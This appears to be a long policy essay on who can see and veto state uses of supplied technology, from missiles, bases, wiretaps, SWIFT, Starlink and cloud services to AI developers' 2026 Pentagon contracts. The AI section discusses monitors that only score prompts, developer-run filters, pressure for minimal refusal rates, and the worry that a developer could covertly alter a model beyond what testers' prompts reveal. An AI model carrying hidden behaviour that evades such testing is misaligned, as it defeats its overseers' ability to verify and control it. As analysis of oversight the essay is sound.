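Western governments tried to control how Ukraine used missiles they had already handed over. This case is closer than the red card to the position of a developer whose model runs on government machines. In May 2024 President Biden allowed Ukraine to fire some American weapons across the border near Kharkiv, but not the long-range ballistic missile known as ATACMS. He permitted ATACMS strikes inside Russia only in November, after months of requests. By September, American officials had said that Russia had already moved many of its aircraft out of range. They gave this as a reason not to lift the restriction, but it also shows that debating a request in public can give the enemy time to prepare before it is approved.

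The restriction returned in 2025. That August, The Wall Street Journal reported that the Pentagon had set up a review in which Hegseth had the final say, and had rejected at least one Ukrainian request. The review also covered Britain's Storm Shadow cruise missiles, because Ukraine relied on American targeting data to use them. The United States could therefore block a strike that Britain had approved. For AI, this suggests that a company supplying a necessary part of a system, such as cloud services or data, may have as much power to block its use as the company that trained the model.

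In October the newspaper reported that the authority had moved from Hegseth to the senior American general in Europe, and that Ukraine had then fired Storm Shadows at a plant in the Russian region of Bryansk. President Trump denied any American involvement. If the report is right, the sequence resembles the one in 1995, when approval also came faster after a military commander took over a key from a civilian. In both cases, though, the people who moved the key may have done so because they had already decided to allow more strikes.

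Ukraine mostly respected the limits even though it had the missiles, because it needed further deliveries and data from the same suppliers. It also built its own long-range drones and missiles, which it could fire at Russia without a supplier's permission. A supplier's veto works best when the client needs the next delivery and has no substitute. Private firms can also hold such a veto, as Starlink's role in Ukraine shows, but they cannot offer a client an alliance in return for its restraint.

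### Bases in the Iran war

A country has more control over how its allies use a runway it owns than over how they use a missile it has given them. Several European governments used that control during the 2026 war that the United States and Israel fought against Iran.

Italy refused to let American military aircraft stop at the Sigonella base in Sicily on their way to the Middle East. Existing agreements did not cover using the base for this war, so the stop needed approval from the Italian parliament (Kington, 2026, *Italy turns away Middle East-bound US military aircraft from Sicily stopover*). Under this arrangement, Italy consents in advance to certain categories of use and decides on anything else separately. Parliament cannot debate a request while a pilot waits for an answer, so for an unplanned stop the rule amounts to a refusal.

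Spain would not let American bombers use the Morón air base for missions against Iran. Britain was more willing, and its base at Fairford hosted bombers that attacked Iran, according to Haberler's *İran savaşında ABD, hangi Avrupa üslerini kullandı?* (2026). Fairford had also hosted the B-52s whose targets Blair wanted to approve in 1999. Britain's understanding with the United States makes emergency use of the bases a joint decision, but in an ordinary bombing campaign Britain is protected in practice because the aircraft need British fuel, airspace and ground crews every day. A government can withdraw these without capturing anything, much as a developer that hosts its own model can switch it off.

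Consent can also endanger the host. *The U.S. Military Struggles to Protect Its Bases Amid Failing Iran War* (Turse, 2026) describes American outposts from Jordan and Kuwait to Britain as increasingly vulnerable to attack. A host government must therefore consider its own safety as well as a mission's merits, as the UN did when Serb forces could seize its peacekeepers. This gives it reason to examine requests carefully, but also to refuse some that are justified.

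In June, Hegseth publicly attacked NATO allies over the refusals, according to the South China Morning Post's *Hegseth blasts Nato for not giving US access to European bases* (2026). The United States still invested in the bases. Altman and Trevithick (2026) reported in *U.S. Expanding B-52 Bomber Capacity At Moron Air Base In Spain* that by August the Americans were enlarging Morón to take more B-52s, although Spain had refused to let bombers fly from there a few months earlier. Presumably they expected Spain to agree to other missions, and south-western Europe has few places to put a heavy bomber.

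## Companies that held a switch over state operations

Spain could keep American bombers off a runway because the runway is on Spanish territory, where Spain makes the law. A company has no such authority to protect it from its own government. Even so, several companies have run equipment or held data that a government needed for surveillance or war, and some have refused to cooperate.

### The employee who switches on a wiretap

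In the United States, investigators who want to tap a phone at the telephone company's exchange need a court order or other lawful authorisation, and one of the company's employees must start the tap. The U.S. Code's *Systems security and integrity* section (47 U.S.C. § 1004) requires the "affirmative intervention of an individual officer or employee of the carrier". The section is part of a 1994 law that also obliged telephone carriers to make their networks tappable. The House committee that reported the bill said agencies would have no authority to activate such taps remotely.

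Investigators typically get a judge's order and serve it on the carrier. An employee checks that the order looks valid and covers the right number and dates, then enters the number into the switch, which sends a copy of the calls to the investigators' recording equipment. The FCC's *Policies and procedures for employee supervision and control* (2021), a rule from the federal telecommunications regulator, makes a senior officer or employee responsible for this step. Staff need both legal authorisation and authorisation from the carrier. The regulator also requires carriers to give investigators a contact they can reach at any hour and to keep a signed record of each interception.

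The carrier's employee does not judge whether the tap is wise, and the carrier must help unless the order is missing or defective. This makes the arrangement weaker than shared consent, but an agency still can't run an illegal tap at the exchange without involving somebody outside the agency. A developer could play the same role by enabling a restricted capability only when it receives a judge's order. Its duty officer would need to recognise a valid order but not to know why the agency suspected anyone.

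### Warrantless surveillance after 2001

In October 2001, President George W. Bush authorised the National Security Agency (NSA) to collect certain international communications of people in the United States without the court orders the law normally required. The agency needed help from telecommunications carriers to do this.

The 1994 rule gave the carriers no clear reason to refuse, because it accepts "other lawful authorization" in place of a court order. A separate statute lets a carrier rely on the attorney general's written certification that no warrant is required. According to a Senate Intelligence Committee report of October 2007, the carriers regularly received letters stating that the president had authorised the activities and that the attorney general had determined them to be lawful. One letter, covering less than 60 days, attributed that determination to the White House counsel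 instead. In March 2004 the Justice Department had refused to confirm that part of the programme was lawful, and the White House counsel had signed the authorisation in its place. The carriers' check on the government therefore depended on a document that the government itself supplied.

A draft history by the NSA's inspector general, which Edward Snowden leaked in 2013, describes how companies differed in their willingness to help the agency. Two carriers contacted the NSA after the September 11 attacks and asked how they could help. Another company declined because it was worried about liability. The NSA stopped pursuing a fourth company, whose general counsel wanted an outside lawyer's opinion, because the agency did not want more people to know.

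The equipment also made the employee's role less important. Mark Klein, a retired AT&T technician, stated in a 2006 court declaration that the company had installed splitters in San Francisco to copy traffic from its fibre-optic cables into a room that only people cleared by the NSA could enter. On this account, employees had to act only once, to install the splitters, and not for each interception. Similarly, an agency with a standing connection to an AI model could run searches without further action by the developer if the developer's consent was needed only for the connection.

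Placing carrier employees inside the FBI did not help either. From 2003, three carriers had staff working in an FBI unit's offices to supply telephone records quickly. The Justice Department's inspector general reported in 2010 that the unit had issued more than 700 letters citing emergencies, many of which did not exist, and had often failed to send the legal papers it promised. FBI staff also requested records by email, in conversation and on Post-it notes. The inspector general concluded that working so closely together, with little supervision, had contributed to the abuses. The carriers' employees saw the requests and could have refused them, but their job was to supply records.

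Qwest, a carrier based in Denver, did refuse to hand over customers' call records. A lawyer for Joseph Nacchio, its chief executive at the time, said Nacchio turned down the request after learning that the government had no warrant and did not want to seek one. Nacchio later alleged, while defending himself against insider-trading charges, that the NSA had punished Qwest by withholding contracts. A jury convicted him, and no court has confirmed the allegation.

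Customers sued the carriers that had cooperated, but Congress ended most of the lawsuits. The FISA Amendments Act of 2008 required courts to dismiss a case if the attorney general certified, with enough evidence, that a carrier had relied on a written assurance that the president had authorised the surveillance and that it was legal. A federal judge dismissed dozens of cases in 2009. Protecting companies that trusted the government's word after an attack is reasonable, but the immunity also removed their strongest financial reason to ask for a court order next time.

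A company that refused could face a heavy penalty. Yahoo challenged surveillance demands under a temporary 2007 law and lost in a secret court in 2008. The government had sought fines of $250,000 a day if Yahoo did not comply, according to documents it released in 2014. Unlike the carriers that accepted the letters, Yahoo at least forced the government to defend its demands before judges.

### Intruders in the interception system

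An intruder who takes over a carrier's wiretapping equipment can use it without a court order or an employee's help. In 2004 and 2005, somebody tapped about 100 mobile phones on Vodafone's Greek network, including the prime minister's. *The Athens Affair* (Prevelakis and Spinellis, 2007) reconstructs the case. The network's Ericsson switches contained wiretapping functions, but Vodafone had not bought the management software needed to run and log lawful taps. The intruders installed a program that activated the functions directly and hid itself. Vodafone discovered the taps only after an update to the intruders' program interfered with text messages.

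Salt Typhoon, a hacking group linked to the Chinese state, also breached American carriers. In November 2024 the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency said the hackers had copied some information subject to court-ordered law enforcement requests. A foreign intelligence service could use such information to learn whom the United States was watching.

In January 2025 the FCC ruled that § 1004 requires carriers to secure their networks against unlawful access in general. A new FCC majority withdrew the ruling in November, arguing that the agency had misread the statute. The two decisions leave it unclear how far a duty to control interception includes a duty to keep hackers out. A developer's consent system would also attract spies, and an intruder might be able to approve searches as well as read the requests for them.

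### SWIFT and the Treasury's searches

SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks, came much closer to shared consent because its representatives could examine and stop individual searches of its data. After the September 11 attacks, the US Treasury began ordering SWIFT to hand over messages stored in the United States. The Treasury searched them to trace terrorists' money under its Terrorist Finance Tracking Program.

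Lichtblau and Risen revealed the programme in The New York Times in June 2006. According to their report, SWIFT's executives grew uneasy and considered pulling out in 2003. They stayed after meeting senior American officials, who agreed to tighter controls, including letting company representatives block a search. The European Commission later appointed a French judge, Jean-Louis Bruguière, to review how the Treasury handled the data. SWIFT's *Eminent European person confirms UST controls and safeguards* reports the Commission's conclusion that the Treasury had respected the safeguards from the start.

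SWIFT stored its messages on identical servers in Europe and the United States until the end of 2009. From January 2010 it used a separate zone on each continent, so the United States needed Europe's agreement to keep receiving some of the data. The European Parliament rejected a first agreement and accepted a revised one in July 2010, according to the European Commission's report on the fifth joint review of the programme. This gave SWIFT's control the backing of an international agreement that the Treasury could not change by itself.

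Under the agreement, the data pass through two checks, the first by Europol, the EU's police agency. The Treasury sends SWIFT a request, normally once a month, with a copy to Europol. SWIFT must hand over the data once Europol confirms that the request is narrow enough. According to the European Commission's *Report on the second joint review of the implementation of the Agreement* (2012), Europol checked 21 requests over 20 months, rejected none, and asked for more information three times. The Treasury's supporting papers grew from 51 to 104 pages in about two years, largely in response to Europol's requests.

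Europol also has an interest in the programme's success, because European authorities receive leads from it. According to the European Commission, responses to European requests contained 47,845 leads in the three years to November 2021.

The second check covers each search. An analyst must enter the evidence linking the search to terrorism before running it. Overseers can then watch the search in real time or review it afterwards, ask for more justification, and block it. The Treasury does not pass on any results until the overseers have finished, even if the search has already run. By the sixth review, SWIFT employed three full-time overseers and the European Commission had appointed one.

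The fifth and sixth joint reviews give these totals:

| Period | Searches checked | Queried | Blocked | Share blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2016 – November 2018 | 39,020 | 645 | 53 | 1 in 736 |
| December 2018 – November 2021 | 29,807 | 697 | 114 | 1 in 261 |

The overseers blocked all of these searches because the search terms were too broad. An analyst could presumably narrow the terms and try again, so a block hindered the Treasury little. The European Commission had expected more training to reduce the number of blocked searches, but the number more than doubled in the next period. It is hard to tell whether the analysts had become less careful or the overseers stricter.

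If the overseers blocked fewer than 0.4 percent of all searches, they can't have wrongly refused much more than 0.4 percent of the proper ones, compared with the 5 percent used in the earlier calculations. With that rate and the other figures unchanged, the second key would be justified if the harm from an improper search were at least about four times the loss from blocking a proper one, down from 52 times. But the refusal rate could also be low because the overseers rarely objected to any search. If they let through nine in ten improper searches, the threshold would be about 38 times.

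The overseers' workload was manageable. In the later period, analysts ran an average of 828 searches a month, or about ten per overseer per working day. That left more time for each search than a nurse has for a dose, though habit could still dull the overseers' attention. They checked most searches in real time and all of them within one working day. An analyst searching for one suspect's associates would probably have had an answer within two hours, at least during office hours.

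The four overseers generally checked different searches, because each could see which ones a colleague had selected and would choose others to avoid duplicating work. For part of the earlier period, some of the EU overseer's security clearances were delayed, so SWIFT's overseer did all the real-time checking and the EU's overseer could only review those searches later.

The overseers also could not see everything. In May 2017, Treasury staff moved some data to faster hardware and forgot to delete the originals. The Treasury discovered this in October 2018 and told the auditors, who confirmed that analysts had not accessed the old data. More seriously, the press alleged in 2013, based on Snowden's documents, that the NSA had obtained SWIFT data outside the agreement. In a statement carried by L24.lt, the European commissioner Cecilia Malmström welcomed American assurances that the United States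 had not breached the agreement. If the NSA did obtain data outside the agreement, the overseers would not have known about those searches.

The official reviews are detailed but not fully independent. The European Commission led the European side and had appointed one of the overseers, and the Treasury could read the fifth report beforehand to identify secrets. After the second review, the European digital rights network EDRi published *Is the Commission's report on Swift agreement biased?* (2013), in which it asked whether the Commission had been impartial. Still, the reviewers examined individual search records, and the totals include refusals. No comparable figures exist for the other companies described here.

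### Starlink coverage in Ukraine

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, could decide on its own where its Starlink satellite internet service worked. Ukraine began using Starlink days after Russia's invasion in February 2022, and its army soon depended on it for communications and drones.

The best-known refusal concerns Crimea. Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023) originally stated that Musk had secretly ordered engineers to switch off Starlink coverage near the Crimean coast in September 2022, causing Ukrainian naval drones to lose their connection on the way to attack the Russian fleet. Musk replied that coverage there had never been active and that he had refused an emergency request to activate it because he did not want SpaceX to be complicit in a major escalation. Isaacson accepted the correction. Musk also said he would have activated the service if the US president had ordered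 it.

Reuters reported in July 2025 that Musk had ordered Starlink coverage cut in areas including parts of the Kherson region in late September 2022, as Ukrainian troops were advancing. Its sources said that soldiers lost contact and drones lost their connection. A SpaceX spokesperson called the report inaccurate. If Reuters was right, Musk withdrew a service that troops were relying on, whereas over Crimea he had declined to extend coverage.

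In September 2022 SpaceX also asked the Pentagon to take over the cost of Ukraine's Starlink service, which it estimated at nearly $400 million for the next year, according to a letter that CNN obtained. Musk publicly withdrew the request in October. SpaceX was bearing real costs, so it would be unfair to call the request extortion, but an army in the middle of an offensive is badly placed to negotiate with its only supplier. In February 2023 SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said that the company had taken steps to stop Ukraine from using Starlink to control drones.

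The Pentagon signed a contract for Starlink service in Ukraine in June 2023, which gave the US government a formal role. Ukraine still relied on Starlink because it had no alternative of similar scale. In February 2026, Ukraine introduced a register of approved terminals, and SpaceX blocked unregistered ones to stop Russian troops from using the service. This is close to shared consent, because a terminal in Ukraine now needs both the Ukrainian government's approval and SpaceX's service. But Ukraine and SpaceX both wanted to exclude Russian users, so the register does not show what would happen if they disagreed about a Ukrainian operation.

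### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft could switch off a customer's cloud services, but it was slow to learn what Unit 8200, Israel's electronic intelligence agency, was doing with them. After Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, met the unit's commander in 2021, the two organisations worked on moving intelligence material into Microsoft's Azure cloud. The unit stored recordings of Palestinians' phone calls there. The Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel's use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, a reprint of a Guardian report, puts the archive at up to 8,000 terabytes, held in the Netherlands.

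Microsoft's terms prohibited mass surveillance of civilians. Microsoft (2025) announced in May that an internal review and an outside firm had found no evidence that Israel's defence ministry had broken the terms. The company acknowledged that it could not see what customers did on their own servers or in Israel's government cloud. But the recordings were in Microsoft's own data centre, so that limitation does not explain why the reviews missed them. A more likely reason is that Microsoft had promised not to look at customers' content.

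On 6 August 2025, The Guardian and two Israeli outlets reported on the archive, and Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate. The investigators reviewed Microsoft's own financial records, documents and messages, but not the ministry's files. They found evidence that the ministry had used storage in the Netherlands and AI services. On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services. He credited The Guardian's sources with information that Microsoft could not obtain itself because of its privacy commitments.

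This took 50 days, and the unit appears to have moved the recordings within days of the article. Intelligence sources told The Guardian that it planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud. Berger (2025), in *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role*, notes that Israeli military officials claimed to have backed up the data and suffered no operational damage. They had reason to play down the effect, but the early transfer makes their claim plausible. Microsoft ended its own part in the surveillance but probably did not stop it.

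Microsoft may also have had trouble getting information from its staff. Globes, an Israeli business newspaper, reported in *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* that company investigators had examined whether local managers were open with headquarters about the ministry's use of Azure. Microsoft's *Israel Subsidiary Leadership Changes* (2026) announced the general manager's departure and praised the office's growth. In its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, Microsoft promised closer attention to how it manages employees' security clearances in some countries and a new channel for reporting concerns. Local staff with clearances may know what a client is doing, but secrecy rules may prevent them from telling the people who can refuse it.

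A footnote to that summary describes something much closer to shared consent. In the weeks after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, Microsoft gave the Israeli government emergency help to rescue hostages, approving some requests and denying others. A technology company can therefore make case-by-case decisions during an emergency. But Microsoft has not published how many requests it denied, how long its decisions took, or why it refused, so outsiders cannot judge whether it decided well.

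Berger argues that companies may be needed as a check, because courts often defer to security agencies, and officials under pressure after an attack have reason to expand surveillance. He also warns that agencies will avoid private suppliers that can cut off their access without notice. The Israeli defence ministry seems to have partly reacted this way. Globes reported in May 2026 that defence units had moved much of their cloud infrastructure to Amazon and Google, although the ministry and Microsoft both wanted to renew their contract on a smaller scale at the end of the year.

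### Project Nimbus

In 2021, Amazon and Google won Project Nimbus, a contract to supply cloud services to the Israeli government. *The Multiverse of Artificial Intelligence* (Campion, 2025) describes services ranging from video calls to machine-learning tools. The companies promised to build data centres in Israel, partly to keep government data out of reach of foreign regulators. The archive in the Netherlands had exposed Microsoft to that kind of regulation.

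The full contract is not public. The Guardian and its partners reported in October 2025, citing Israeli government documents, that Google and Amazon could not restrict how Israel used their products, even if a use broke their normal terms. Suspending the service could bring financial penalties and a lawsuit. The report also said that if a foreign court ordered a company to hand over Israeli data and keep quiet about it, the company would secretly alert Israel by paying it a sum in shekels based on the dialling code of the court's country.

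Google and Amazon both denied evading their legal obligations. Google has also said that the contract is not aimed at sensitive military or intelligence work. Globes gives a weaker version of the terms, reporting a belief that they make unilateral cancellation difficult. If The Guardian's account is accurate, the companies can still technically switch off the service but have given up the contractual right to do so, much as an AI developer does when it accepts an all-lawful-uses term.

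The Israeli government apparently expected its suppliers to come under pressure. In 2021 a finance ministry lawyer told reporters that the tender's terms would prevent the companies from shutting down services in response to a boycott. A client can negotiate away a supplier's veto before any dispute arises, especially when several suppliers are competing for the contract.

### When companies refused

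The table compares these arrangements. It treats the reported Nimbus terms and the disputed Starlink accounts as unconfirmed.

| Case | What the company could see | Who could stop the use | Legal basis | After a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary US wiretap | The order, number and dates | A judge, or the carrier if the order is defective | Federal statute | A court can compel the carrier |
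| US surveillance after 2001 | That it was supplying data, but often not the purpose | The carriers, by withholding access | Presidential authorisation, later statutes | The NSA used other carriers; a court forced Yahoo to comply |
| SWIFT | Each search and its justification | Any overseer | Initially a deal with the Treasury, from 2010 an EU–US agreement | The analyst could presumably narrow the search |
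| Starlink | Where terminals were being used | SpaceX | Company decisions and contracts | No service near Crimea; other effects disputed |
| Microsoft | Storage, spending and service use | Microsoft | Terms of service | The unit moved its data |
| Project Nimbus | Unclear | Reportedly only the client | Negotiated contract | No publicly known refusal |

Seeing a request was not enough to make anyone refuse it. The carriers' employees at the FBI and SWIFT's overseers both worked inside government offices and saw individual requests, but the employees were there to supply records and the overseers were there to check searches. The overseers also had a written right to block searches, kept a log that outsiders later inspected, and worked alongside someone appointed by another government. These differences probably explain much of why the two groups acted differently, though the FBI unit also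 handled requests much less formally. Anyone placing a developer's engineers inside an agency would need to make checking requests their main job.

Companies also refused more often when the consequences were small. Blocking a SWIFT search delayed one query. Cutting off Unit 8200 put a customer relationship at risk, and Microsoft did it only after press reports and employee protests. Starlink is an exception, because its refusal may have led to deaths, but Ukraine could not easily switch to another supplier. When the client could switch, as the NSA and Unit 8200 could, a refusal mostly changed which company did the work.

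For an AI developer, the most important difference among these cases is whether the company refused its own government or a foreign one. SWIFT, SpaceX and Microsoft all used their vetoes against foreign governments. Most of the large American carriers cooperated when their own government approached them after 2001, and Musk said he would have obeyed his own president over Crimea. Qwest and Yahoo did resist their own government, and both objected that it had no warrant. Their resistance suggests that a developer will find it easier to refuse its own government if the law requires a specific document that the government cannot produce.

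## What AI developers can see and stop in government systems

What AI developers can see and stop in the US Department of War's systems depends on their contracts and on who runs the computers. They have no equivalent of the wiretap law, which requires a carrier's own employee to start each tap. In July 2025 the department signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to build prototypes of military AI tools. In 2026 it made further deals to put models on its classified networks. Most of the terms are secret, but The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract papers it obtained through a lawsuit, and Anthropic described its own system in sworn declarations when it sued the department.

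The four contracts from 2025 let the developers advise the department on general questions. The department can brief them on missions and threats, and they comment on its plans for adopting AI and forecast the risks of future models. The Intercept reports no right for them to be consulted about a particular operation.

### Claude Gov

From March 2025 the department used Claude Gov, a set of models that Anthropic made for national security customers and delivered through partner companies. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the commercial version of Claude can detect some harmful requests as they arrive and sometimes block them, but Claude Gov has only a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score and records it. The monitor can't block a request or change an answer. Anthropic can't read the scores, though a government inspector could presumably use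 them to find suspicious searches.

Anthropic's usage policy for the department was looser than its commercial one. By January 2026 it allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It still banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but Anthropic could not directly see whether the department complied.

This lack of information mattered during the war with Iran. The Wall Street Journal reported in March that US Central Command was using Claude to help identify targets. When Bloomberg asked Dario Amodei whether his company's tools had played a part in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know, according to The Intercept. The court's findings make his answer believable, though a chief executive might prefer not to know such a thing.

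A developer in this position can ask its business partners how the government is using its model, but officials may trust it less for asking. An Anthropic executive once questioned Claude's use in a military operation while talking to one of the department's software suppliers. Amodei later assured the department that Anthropic had no objection, but officials still cited the question as a reason to distrust the company.

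### How a new version gets approved

A Claude Gov model does not change once the department has it. It does not learn from officials' questions, and Anthropic cannot patch it like ordinary software. To change anything, Anthropic has to train a new model that replaces the old one.

The department and its cloud providers then test the new model's security and behaviour. They give it prompts that imitate the work it will do, and compare its answers with a baseline and with people's answers. Anthropic responds to their feedback but does not run or supervise the tests. The model goes into use only if the department approves it.

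A new version therefore needs the agreement of both sides, even though individual uses don't. Suppose Anthropic trained its next model to refuse to search bulk records of Americans. The department could reject that model and keep the old one, but it would fall further behind with each release it turned down. The developer has more influence when the new model is a bigger improvement over the old one, but only over whole categories of use.

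The department sees this influence as a danger. Its lawyers argued that Anthropic could "preemptively and surreptitiously" alter a model before delivering it. They offered no evidence that the department's tests would miss such a change, and they conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. But the worry is reasonable if it applies to every developer, because testers can only find behaviour that their prompts bring out.

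The Washington Examiner's October opinion article *Silicon Valley can’t own the Pentagon’s kill switch* argues that the government should always be able to stop a model, freeze an approved version, return to an earlier one and keep working if it falls out with the supplier. With Claude Gov, the department could freeze a version by not replacing it. That would protect the department from an unwelcome change, but leave it working with an ageing model.

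### The January 2026 memorandum

In a memorandum of 9 January 2026, Hegseth gave Department of War officials 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services (Department of War, 2026). He also told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints" that might limit lawful military work.

This all-lawful-uses term leaves the department to judge, at least at first, what is lawful. Some of the relevant rules are its own directives, which it can rewrite without asking Congress. The memorandum does not specify who should run the filters around a model, and arrangements differ considerably among the developers that accepted the term.

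Officials must also deploy the newest models within 30 days of their public release, and treat this as a main criterion when they choose suppliers. This makes the department more dependent on new versions, so a developer can do it more harm by refusing to supply one. It also leaves little time for testing. Hegseth accepted this, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

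He tried to limit the dependence by ordering systems whose parts other companies could replace without the main contractor's help. Emil Michael told reporters in September that relying on a single model had been a mistake, whichever company made it. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports his estimate that the department had moved about 90 percent of its classified work off Claude. Staff using Maven, a military system from the software company Palantir, had newer versions of ChatGPT and Grok instead. The move had taken more than six months, even with a presidential order. A developer can cause trouble by withholding a model while the government depends on it alone, but much less once rivals' models are installed.

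Claude looks unlikely to return to this work for now. A federal appeals court upheld Anthropic's exclusion from military contracts on 25 September (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case (Constantin, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, October 2026).

### OpenAI's filters and contract wording

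OpenAI reached its agreement on 27 February 2026, the day President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. It accepted the term that Anthropic had refused, which lets the department use its models for "all lawful purposes". But OpenAI says the deal rules out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions, such as a "social credit" system.

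The limit on weapons applies only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If the department dropped such a requirement, this sentence by itself would no longer forbid the use. OpenAI says the contract refers to the laws and policies as they stand today, so later changes can't loosen it. But the wording it has published gives a date only for a 2023 directive on autonomous weapons. The unpublished parts may settle whether later changes apply.

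OpenAI also relies on deploying its models only in the cloud. It puts no copies on "edge devices", meaning computers in the field such as those on board a drone, and argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need such a copy. But a weapon with a good data link might be able to take instructions from a model in the cloud, so the restriction probably makes it harder, but not impossible, to use OpenAI's models in fully autonomous weapons.

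The surveillance clause drew the most criticism. OpenAI's first version prohibited "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information and required compliance with existing surveillance law. Tech Policy Press objected that the government considers some domestic mass surveillance legal, so a promise to obey the law would not prevent it. Fortune (2026) reported that legal experts had similar doubts about the large-scale analysis of Americans' data. *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* (Glover, 2026) notes that critics questioned whether the limits would hold under existing law. On 2 March OpenAI closed the most obvious gap by adding its ban on "deliberate" tracking, which covers purchased data.

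Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI also runs its own filters, and it says it keeps "full discretion" over its safeguards. A filter that blocks requests works like a veto over a category of use, while one that only flags them gives the developer notice. OpenAI describes its filters as a way to verify that nobody crosses its limits, which sounds more like notice. But its spokesperson Nate Evans has said that its tools refuse uses that cross those limits, so the models or the filters presumably block some requests.

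The two companies have criticized each other's arrangements. OpenAI wrote that other developers had cut back their safeguards and relied mainly on usage policies, which is a fair description of Claude Gov. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater". Records of what the filters flagged and what happened next would help settle the argument, as the published totals did for SWIFT's overseers, but OpenAI has not released any.

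A contract amendment dated 27 February lets OpenAI place engineers in "warfighting support settings", including the headquarters that direct military operations, to help officials install and use the system. Like the carriers' employees at the FBI, these engineers may see a great deal, but they are there to keep the service running. The government completely blacked out the amendment's "System Oversight" section. The Intercept found no such section in the papers it received for Google and xAI, but the government had not yet released those companies' agreements for classified networks, which could include one.

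Another document suggests that the department wanted OpenAI's models to refuse as few requests as possible. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) quotes a clause in it asking for "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI said that the document was the department's draft, that it had rejected the wording and that the signed contract left it out. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. Even if OpenAI's account is correct, the department tried to negotiate terms that would minimize trained refusals, the one safeguard that stays with a model wherever it runs.

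Outsiders can't check most of this against the contract itself. The Intercept (2026) reported in March that the department had "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies would not use OpenAI's services, which may or may not be a binding term. An OpenAI official told one critic that she had no obligation to share the wording. The promise may also cover less than it appears to, because an exclusion that names one organisation does not necessarily cover another that works closely with it. Poulson reported in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed amid degradation of transparency* that OpenAI had a separate $3.5 million contract with US Cyber Command, the military's cyberwarfare branch. Paul Nakasone, an officer who previously led both Cyber Command and the National Security Agency, now sits on OpenAI's board.

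### Google gives up a veto

Google agreed in April 2026 to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models for all lawful purposes on classified networks. Its terms are reportedly more permissive than OpenAI's, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). The news site The Information, which first reported the deal, said that Google must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* quotes another clause, which gives Google no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making".

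That clause mentions only lawful decisions, so Google might argue that it can still refuse an unlawful one. But it would have to find out about the decision first, and the department would already have concluded that the decision was lawful. Google learns slightly more from its duty to adjust filters. If officials ask it to loosen a filter on bulk personal records, it learns what kind of work they have in mind, though it apparently can't refuse. An agency planning something like the night-time search could make that request weeks earlier, and would then not need to ask Google for anything once it had a suspect.

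In a statement published by 9to5Google, Google defended the deal as part of a consensus that nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight". If that condition applies to both uses, mass surveillance would be acceptable with appropriate human oversight. OpenAI's published ban on domestic surveillance has no such exception.

Fortune (2026) reported in May that Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, said he had spent two months trying to prevent the agreement. He described its limits as "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". More than 600 Google employees signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, about the company's classified work.

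Defenders of the clause can point out that military suppliers do not normally get a veto. Amy Zegart, in her essay for Langlotz and colleagues, compares a developer that wants one to the maker of an F-35 component demanding a say in how the air force uses the plane. Her comparison is fair for command but works less well for technical judgement, because a component does one job that its maker has tested, whereas officials can give a general-purpose model a job nobody has tested it for. A right to be consulted would address that problem without giving Google any power over operations, but the reported terms don't include one.

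### The other suppliers

In May 2026 the department signed agreements for its classified networks with seven companies. DW lists them as OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, the chipmaker Nvidia, SpaceX (which now owns xAI) and Reflection, a start-up that makes open-source models. Fortune reports that OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon accepted terms similar to Google's. Because Fortune includes OpenAI, "similar" probably refers to the all-lawful-uses term and not to who controls the filters.

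These companies have different roles, so they differ in what they could stop. Microsoft and Amazon run large clouds, so they may be able to switch off models that other companies trained. If the department runs a downloadable Reflection model on its own machines, Reflection cannot stop it. Nvidia is even less involved in how customers use its products. The New York Times reported in August that software on Nvidia chips was guiding fully autonomous drones, but a chipmaker would not normally know a drone's target.

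The table shows what the published and reported terms gave each developer as of December 2026. The Anthropic column describes Claude Gov before the department began to replace it.

| Control point | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | xAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The department or its contractors hold a fixed copy | In the cloud only, with no copies on field devices | Not public | Not public; anyone can hold a copy of an openly released model |
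| Hosting | Partner companies and the department | Cloud | Classified network; operator not public | Microsoft and Amazon run their own clouds; other details not public |
| Safeguards | Training, plus risk scores that Anthropic cannot read | Training, plus filters that OpenAI runs and updates | Google adjusts filters at the government's request | Not public |
| Updates | Anthropic offers a new model; the department tests and approves it | OpenAI updates its filters; terms for new models not public | Not public | Not public |
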